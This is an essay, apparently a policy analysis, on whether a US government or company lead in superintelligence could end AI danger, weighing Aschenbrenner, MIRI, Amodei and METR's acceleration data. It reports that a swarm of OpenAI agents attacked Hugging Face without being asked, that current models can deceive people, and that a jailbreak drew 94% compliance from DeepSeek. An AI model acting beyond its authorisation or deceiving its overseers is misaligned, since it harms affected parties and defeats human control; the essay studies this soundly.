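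Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes Trump as saying it would coordinate federal efforts to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". The other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the federal personnel agency. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force is not a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. In mid-October, Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* described how the Force had told the companies to report incidents.

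Clayton's remarks come closer than the other official statements to the argument for racing to end the danger. AFP reported them in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He said that failing to be first would increase the risks, especially from adversaries, and added, "Being first will better enable us to address those risks." Like Aschenbrenner, he connects winning with safety, but he was talking about addressing risks for the American people and did not explain how being first would stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe. The Force's public purpose is to keep the lead and manage the risks at home.

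The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The law firm Bracewell's article *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. One of its purposes is to protect American leadership in AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. That resembles the lockdown in Aschenbrenner's sequence, but the lockdown would prevent theft by moving researchers to a guarded site, which is very different from prosecuting people afterwards.

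### How his forecasts have done

Aschenbrenner expected the alarm to start with frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself. "Somewhere around 26/27", the mood in Washington would turn sombre and officials would ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, the intelligence explosion would follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

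The early part of this forecast looks accurate. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. By October, according to the AFP report in the Khaleej Times, attitudes to AI in Washington had soured and an intelligence chief was leading the government's AI work.

Many voters want lawmakers to curb or slow AI, partly because they fear for their jobs, whereas he thought fear would lead officials to take over the technology and build it faster under tight security. Trump has resisted both a slowdown and tighter regulation, and has asked the companies to police themselves. By December 2026 the laboratories were still separate businesses, and there was no public sign that their researchers were moving to a secure site. A secret project is possible, but it would be hard to hide if Harris and Harris are right about its energy use.

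A supporter could reply that the Manhattan Project also began slowly. After Einstein warned the president in 1939, the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium that achieved little at first, and the physicist Enrico Fermi had to wait months for $6,000 for research. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. The Force could be a modern version of that committee, and Aschenbrenner's deadline is still up to two years away. However, he predicts only "some form of" government project, and almost any increase in federal involvement could count as one. Whether the leading laboratories merge or Congress appropriates trillions of dollars would be a much clearer test.

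### The securitisation critique

Critics of Aschenbrenner have also questioned whether he is only making a prediction. They draw on securitisation theory, from international relations, which holds that people turn an issue into a security matter by presenting it as one. Someone with authority declares that the issue threatens the survival of something valuable, and if the audience agrees, normally unacceptable measures become possible. For example, a country might tolerate a foreign power station whose pollution kills ten of its citizens a year, but go to war over a missile that kills five.

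The critics argue that Aschenbrenner makes a contest over superintelligence more likely by describing it as one the United States must win. They rely on a 2023 doctoral thesis by the political scientist Nathan Sears on how great powers responded to possible threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that states tended to fail when they treated the danger as a matter of national survival, and did better when they saw it as a threat to everyone, as they did with the ozone layer.

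This is a serious problem for the plan to use the lead for safety work. A government would first have to believe that falling behind means ruin, or it wouldn't pay for the Project. Then, once it was two years ahead, it would have to feel secure enough to stop for six months. Governments have struggled to recognise or act on a lead before. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s many American officials wrongly believed there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. A security establishment that can't recognise a comfortable lead, or doesn't trust it, will keep racing.

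Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that these are claims about the world, and reasonable to make if true. If superintelligence would let one state disarm another, governments will notice even if no one writes an essay about it. The direction of causation in Sears's cases is also unclear. States may talk about national survival because their interests already conflict, and if so, describing the problem differently would not have helped much. Nuclear nonproliferation is especially disputed. The critics count it as a partial success for thinking about humanity as a whole, while Aschenbrenner attributes it to American power.

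Events in 2026 partly support both sides. American officials talk about AI mainly as a race to lead the world, as the critics feared. But this has not ruled out diplomacy with the main rival, since iDNES.cz also reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for safety measures. The critics' warning about using a lead for safety remains untested, because no government has yet had to decide whether to give up part of a large AI lead for that purpose.

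### MIRI's assessment of a national project

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a US national project with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction from AI. They favour building the means to stop AI development worldwide and then using them. The other scenarios are a "light touch" world, in which private companies continue much as they do now, and a world in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. These are their ratings:

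| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings, a national project is safer than the light-touch world only on misuse, because the government can keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. It is worse for war and for "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's main defence of the Project, that private development would be more dangerous.

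The ratings are two researchers' judgements rather than the result of a calculation. They also cover only how dangerous each scenario would be, not how hard it would be to bring about. Barnett and Scher accept that an international halt would be difficult to implement and would not be a complete strategy. Its low danger ratings will not persuade someone who thinks a halt is impossible.

They also list seven ways a national project could fail. The United States might not have a sufficient lead. Dangerous capabilities might spread to terrorists or rogue states. The race might cause a war. Progress might stall because chips run short or AI proves less useful for AI research than people hope. The project might build a misaligned AI and lose control of it. The project might control its AI but still be unable to overcome nuclear deterrence. Or it might fail politically, most obviously if someone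 used the AI to seize power.

A national project can also fail politically by doing too little. A government might be so worried about abuse of power that it never uses its superintelligence to secure the world, or the public might reject the necessary measures as too intrusive. The oversight that makes a project more trustworthy could therefore also make it less able to end the danger.

Barnett and Scher's strongest practical criticism is that supporters of a national project haven't explained how it would use its victory. They ask what the decisive advantage would consist of and how the world would then reach a state with no significant yearly risk of extinction. They suggest it could be much safer to choose a specific strategic capability in advance and build only enough AI to get it. Harris and Harris similarly recommend narrow tools. But a government can follow this advice only if it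 knows which capability would be enough, and neither pair has publicly identified one.

A national project might also switch from racing to seeking a halt. Its security measures and intelligence on rivals would help enforce the halt, and a merged project would leave fewer American developers to stop. Barnett and Scher would like any project to watch for signs that it has become too dangerous and to be ready to switch. The people in charge might then have to give up their power, and they would have to persuade rivals already alarmed by the race to stop too.

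Their assessment depends partly on their belief that near-term superintelligence would escape human control by default. Someone more optimistic about alignment might argue that a merged project with a two-year lead could use the time well, and would rate it lower on "loss of control" than the light-touch world. The high rating for war would remain, because better alignment would not reassure rivals. It would not remove the risk of dictatorship either, since someone trying to seize power would also want an obedient system.

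## The company-led version

Private companies have been working towards superintelligence for years, and several of their leaders think it could cause human extinction. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority.

The companies usually give three reasons for building superintelligence despite the risk. The first is that others would carry on if they stopped. The second is that a careful company at the frontier can do safety research that outsiders can't, and can set standards that its rivals copy. The third is that the leading company can slow down when the danger is greatest without losing its lead.

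A company has no army and can't order its rivals to stop, so it can't complete the task that Aschenbrenner assigns to his Project. It can try to make the transition less dangerous, or try to put a friendly government in a position to do the rest. In their public statements from 2023 to 2026, the companies shift between these two aims and say surprisingly little about how the danger would end.

### Others will build it anyway

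In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The two men and several others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and a group of colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, aiming to put safety first. Musk started another company, xAI, in 2023. Each group distrusted the companies already in the field and gave them another competitor.

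For one company deciding alone, the argument is fairly strong. Leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a November 2026 essay by Amodei, as summarised in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the leader shut down, someone else would probably match its best model within months. Close competition gives a careful company a better excuse for taking part, but it also leaves less time for safety work before rivals catch up.

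The argument is weaker against a joint halt than against one company stopping alone. If all the leading American companies stopped at once, the "someone else" would have to be a developer further behind, probably in China. Amodei (2026) relies on this step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a claim about whether China would join a halt, which can't be settled by showing how quickly one American company would replace another.

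A careful company might do harm by joining the race to superintelligence, even if others would certainly build it anyway. Suppose one of several careless companies will build it first, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. A careful company whose methods carry a 15% risk enters the race and has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. The overall risk falls to about 26%. But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry. If that pressure adds more than about four percentage points to every company's risk, the world would have been safer without the careful company. If its rivals copy enough of its methods to bring their own risk down to 25%, the pressure can add up to 7.5 points before the careful company does net harm.

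Much depends on whether rivals copy the careful company. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and his best evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This plausibly explains how improvements that require little sacrifice spread, but it doesn't show that a rival would copy a practice that meant losing the lead, such as delaying a model for a year.

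Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that it works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this shows Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which encourages other companies to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

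### The 2023 statements

Altman set out OpenAI's reasoning in "Planning for AGI and beyond", a post from February 2023. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow "takeoff" from AGI to much more powerful systems. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to learn from real systems and society time to adapt.

He thought an early start would make a slow takeoff more likely because it would leave less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could use for AI but don't yet. If developers stopped training larger models for five years while chip factories kept running, they could use five years' worth of extra chips as soon as they started again, and progress that would have been gradual might happen in months. Bostrom's worry that a pause could end in a more explosive advance is partly the same idea.

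The overhang is a reason to use chips as they become available, but a poor reason to increase demand for them. Chip makers build factories because AI companies buy chips, so a successful AI company makes the stock larger. In early 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI hurried to use up a limited supply. Even with a shortage of chips, takeoff could still be fast if AI systems get good at finding more efficient algorithms.

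Altman expected that the leading developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. He did not say that OpenAI had to win, and the company's 2018 charter promised that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead. He warned of grievous harm from a misaligned superintelligence, or from an autocratic regime with a decisive lead, but did not claim that an early AGI in OpenAI's hands would end either danger. He argued for speed mainly as a way to lower transition risk.

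Two weeks later, Anthropic published "Core Views on AI Safety," which gave a different reason for building powerful models: safety researchers need them. Some safety methods work only on large models, and some of the worst problems might appear only when AI gets close to human ability, so researchers limited to small, old systems could miss them.

The company admitted it didn't know how hard the problem would be and described three possibilities. In the optimistic case, existing methods are nearly good enough already. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can make very powerful AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and persuade the world's institutions to prevent anyone from building it.

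Research on frontier models requires a company to stay near the frontier, but not to lead. Anthropic at first made some effort not to lead. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and did not release it until other companies had public systems closer to its level. In the pessimistic case, the company would be trying to stop the race, which is the opposite of racing to a stable endpoint. But Anthropic warned that it might be hard to tell which case is true until dangerous systems are close, and by then it would have investors and customers who wanted it to continue.

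### The entente

Amodei came much closer to a plan for ending the contest in "Machines of Loving Grace", his October 2024 essay on the good AI might do. The essay is about "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He saw no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace by itself, so democracies would have to make sure it did. His best guess was that they should use an "entente strategy".

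Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies first seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips, expanding its AI systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition then uses AI to gain military superiority and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei calls these the stick and the carrot, and compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.

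As more countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by accepting the same bargain, in which they give up competing, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. The democracies may then be able to make their temporary lead last. On an optimistic view, Amodei wrote, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

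Aschenbrenner published a similar proposal four months earlier, but his deal comes only when victory is in sight, while Amodei's coalition starts recruiting early and grows. Gradual growth would let countries see whether the coalition keeps its promises before they have to depend on them. It would also give an excluded rival years to watch its position worsen and decide whether to respond.

The entente is meant to counter authoritarian power, and Amodei set aside most of AI's other dangers in that essay to describe what success would look like. If the entente worked, no autocracy could use AI to conquer or undermine the democracies. But a company inside the coalition could still lose control of a system, and a small group could still use AI to make a pathogen. The physicist Max Tegmark objected that nobody knew how to control what the coalition would be racing to build.

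The real 1991 was not much like a stable endpoint either. Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union dissolved. India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, North Korea followed in 2006, and China grew into a serious rival within a generation. American superiority was enormous, but it didn't remove the existing danger and it didn't last. Amodei offered the idea as a hopeful guess and said it would require extraordinarily wise decisions, so it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast. Still, it is the most complete account by the head of an AI company of how a lead could become a lasting settlement.

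### A passage with an end, and a contest without one

By January 2026 Amodei was writing mainly about risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes AI as a "rite of passage" for the human species, leading to an adult civilisation that has dealt with the risks. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appearing in about 2027. The country might have hostile goals of its own, help terrorists, serve a dictator, wreck the job market or change the world too fast for anyone to cope. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

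Amodei's image of adolescence implies a dangerous period that ends, but in his account no single winner ends it. He wanted companies to act voluntarily and governments to pass narrow rules, with stronger ones if the evidence of danger grew. He thought nobody could stop the technology or slow it down much. At most, he saw room for a modest slowdown, in which democracies kept advanced chips from autocracies and used the resulting lead to build more carefully. Aschenbrenner proposed using a lead the same way, but he expected rival projects to then surrender, which is not part of Amodei's account.

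In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two ways the competition between the United States and China might look in 2028, by which time the company expected AI to be transforming the world. When the paper came out, American models were at least several months ahead. Anthropic wanted democracies to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and thought they might be able to if the United States enforced its chip controls better and stopped Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models. Otherwise, China might catch up or take the lead.

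Anthropic's case rests mostly on computing power. It cites one analysis that expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip maker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another expects tighter export controls to leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. These figures make a longer American lead plausible, but Chinese laboratories had stayed within months of the frontier despite the shortage. Anthropic says they did so partly by getting around the controls.

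Anthropic also argues that a longer lead would make AI safer, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful at present. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

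Those numbers are a reason to worry about misuse if Chinese models take the lead, but they are not evidence that anyone in either country can control a superintelligence. American companies also put pressure on each other to cut corners. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are a few months apart, and a two-year lead over China would not widen those gaps.

The same document undercuts any plan to win once and for all. Anthropic warns that the word "race" is misleading here, because it suggests that one country could cross a finish line and win for good. It expects an "ongoing contest for advantage" over the values and rules of a world full of AI. This view is reasonable, and someone who holds it can consistently want to stay ahead of China. But if there is no finish line, a country that uses part of its lead for safety has to win that time back later, and it can never stop worrying about its rivals.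 The document doesn't explain how staying 12 to 24 months ahead would bring the yearly risk of catastrophe close to zero.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, brings back the coalition and gives it more to do. Its members would share chips and deny them to adversaries, defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression at home. He compares a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. Members would remain sovereign, and the coalition would gradually admit less democratic countries willing to meet its standards.

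Amodei writes that ideally "the entire world would eventually join" the coalition. If every country joined and obeyed the rules, and the rules worked, the result might be a stable endpoint. It would resemble the kind of singleton that Bostrom thought states could create by agreement, although Amodei proposes no central authority to enforce it. If some countries stay out, he expects the coalition to be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them. The dangerous period would then continue, with democracies in a stronger position.

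### Pacing the frontier

In September, Amodei changed his advice about speed, saying in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

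If Amodei is right about the acceleration, it also counts against Altman's hope in 2023 that an early start would lead to a slow takeoff. But some of Amodei's evidence comes from inside his own company, where outsiders can't easily check it.

He defends his earlier opposition to a pause by arguing that researchers would have had only the models of 2023 to study, and that using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks the models of 2026 are worth studying because they can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. This is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late.

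The plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of agreement for that last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

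Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But he doesn't want China to overtake the United States in the meantime, and Freedom Bunker reports that in his November essay he put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is shorter than the extra time he wants, so either China must slow down too or the lead must grow.

That is why Amodei also asks for tighter chip controls. The New Indian Express column complains that he wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States. Otherwise, he has to give up one of them. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a CBS interview, called China's possible refusal to slow down the toughest dilemma.

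Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei doesn't explain which capabilities matter or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

The other company heads mostly welcomed the essay. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman agreed on 12 September "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too. He added the next day that companies didn't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition rules. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026),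 he implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

Company heads couldn't settle the matter by agreeing among themselves, because the plan depends on governments. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

In November Amodei followed up with proposals for legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version with an exception for safety work, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Google, meanwhile, had released four new frontier models since mid-October.

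Pacing is meant to make the transition safer by lowering p(T) in the survival formula. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", so he evidently expects things to get safer later. But he doesn't say what would mark the end of that stretch, or claim that Anthropic or the United States could end it by reaching superintelligence first. In late 2026 he was further from the idea of racing to end the danger than he had been in October 2024.

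### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic would profit from almost every version of this argument. The argument first justified building larger models to get ahead, and Anthropic was already in front by the time pacing became the priority. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower one. A limit that slows every developer equally tends to keep the leader ahead. Amodei even says that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

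Some critics think the warnings are marketing. Quartz read the January essay as partly a "positioning statement", and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some people took the September one for a ploy before the share sale. Others worry about the regulations that might follow. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, wrote that established companies with many lawyers would write them and shut everyone else out.

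Jacob Coxon's account counts against the marketing theory. He trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning in September 2026. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which he says that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and that executives tend to tone this down in public. But he doesn't think sincerity excuses them. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of "gambling with our lives". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been open about both the benefits and the risks.

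Amodei replies that people fear AI because they correctly see that it is dangerous, and he rejects the idea that the industry needs "better marketing". He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to stick to its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. In February 2026, for example, it weakened its commitment to pause.

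The November proposals are some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants rules only to protect itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted to avoid trouble for itself would ask for a law that covered smaller companies too, overrode state laws and limited its liability.

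The six-week delay is harder to interpret. Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race, and no law required it. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence about motives, but investors did not seem to think the company was giving up much. A delay long enough to let a rival overtake Anthropic would be a much better test of them, and the company would now have to explain it to shareholders.

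## Whether a lead becomes decisive capability

Amodei estimates that the leading American laboratories are a few months apart and that China is rarely more than a year behind. People who want to race believe that a lead of this length, or somewhat longer, could soon let one side overrule everyone else. They argue that once AI begins to do AI research, the leader will improve faster and the gap will widen. The leader would then use its better AI on weapons and factories until its forces could defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent. Researchers have started to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but the claim about defeating nuclear powers depends on weapons nobody has built.

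### What a lead is worth

One common measure of AI ability is the length of task a system can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Suppose this length doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates. A six-month lead is then one and a half doublings, so the leader's systems can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. A two-year lead is six doublings, or tasks 64 times as long.

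Another way to measure a lead is by how much research the leader can do before its rival catches up. If AI makes research ten times faster, a six-month lead is equivalent to five years of progress at the old pace.

| Lead | Factor in task length | Progress if research runs twice as fast | Progress if it runs ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1 year | 5 years |
| 1 year | 8 | 2 years | 10 years |
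| 2 years | 64 | 4 years | 20 years |

None of these numbers measures military power. An AI that can handle tasks 64 times as long doesn't make its owner's army 64 times as likely to win. The factor isn't a consistent measure of AI ability either, because it depends so much on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the length of task AIs can handle about 20 times higher for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than for the standard set used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. If that length doubles every four months, switching from one set of tasks to the other makes as much difference as a 17-month lead.

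The gap in capability can also widen without the lead time growing. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. While progress is slow, the two have similar systems. During an intelligence explosion, the leader might have superintelligence while the rival's best system is about as capable as a good human researcher. When the leader's progress levels off, the rival reaches the same level six months later. The leader therefore has a large advantage only briefly, and must either use it then or stop the rival from catching up.

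### How much AI speeds up AI research

An intelligence explosion depends on whether better AI tools speed up research more than harder problems slow it down. If the first new generation of AI takes six months to build and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, any number of generations could be built within 20 months, until progress reached some physical limit. If each generation instead takes 10% longer than the one before because the easy discoveries have run out, progress slows even though AI is doing much of the work.

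Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. By its count, this rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although the company used its own models to make the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

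Leading a project doesn't necessarily make it much faster. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic then let METR's researchers spend 11 weeks inside the company checking the claim.

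In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

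According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the test scores are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. This may mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors, which would support the case for a widening gap, or that the twofold figure partly reflects peculiarities in one company's results.

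Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also said that publishing the reasons for the speedup could show others how to go faster. If he is right, part of the leader's advantage is ideas that a rival could copy.

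Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the company as a whole has achieved. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, so people may be exaggerating. The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the total gain. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research runs only about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, research would run only 2.2 times as fast. To reach the tenfold speed in the table, AI would have to accelerate more than 90% of the work.

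AI may reach decisive capability soon. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in its current view.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, quickly changed its mind after METR's report. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened its forecasts only slightly. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a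 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was that METR's estimate implied a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of their original scenario. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

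Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these forecasts rely too much on tests with clear answers. He compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on the tasks its staff give to AI. In that data, the length of task that AI completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't released enough detail, so he and METR are largely looking at different companies.

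Both could be right, because AI might be improving twice as fast on well-specified problems but only slowly on messy work. An intelligence explosion might need mostly the ability to solve well-specified problems, since AI researchers can run an experiment on a computer and score the result. Designing and producing a new weapon involves much more messy work, so a leader could get far ahead in AI research before it gets far ahead militarily.

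### Keeping rivals from catching up

Estimates of the American lead, such as Anthropic's in May, are uncertain partly because companies don't release all their models. METR found that Anthropic had three internal models better than any available to the public. The American lead may therefore be longer than comparisons of released models suggest, unless Chinese laboratories are also holding back their best work.

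More computing power could help the leader pull further ahead. Anthropic argues that laboratories discover better algorithms by running experiments, so having more chips also helps a laboratory improve its algorithms. If AI does the research, the leader can also use its extra computing power to run more AI researchers.

Theft could shrink a lead. Aschenbrenner expects American algorithms to be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he warns in Situational Awareness that China could steal them. If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the United States by being less careful. The theft still wouldn't make the two sides equal, because a thief with a tenth of the computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies.

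Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a rival learn from the leader's model without breaking into its systems. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model private, but then it loses the revenue from selling access, which it needs to pay for the next model.

Secrets might become easier to keep as AI takes over the research. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would become much rarer once no humans held the important knowledge, and that a project deep into an intelligence explosion would be hard for a less advanced rival to hack. This is plausible for ideas that people now carry from job to job. But the AI's weights would still be files that someone could steal, and removing the humans who understand the research would leave fewer people able to check what the AI was doing.

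### From better research to better weapons

The Gulf War of 1991 is Aschenbrenner's main example of what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. Situational Awareness reports that 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and that the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth aircraft. He thinks a much shorter lead in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

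His comparison requires far faster research than anyone has yet measured. Getting 20 years of progress from a two-year lead would require weapons research to run ten times faster, while METR found about a twofold speed-up, and only for AI research. He is writing about a world with superintelligence, so today's figure doesn't refute him. But weapons research also needs materials, test ranges and prototypes, which faster thinking doesn't speed up as much.

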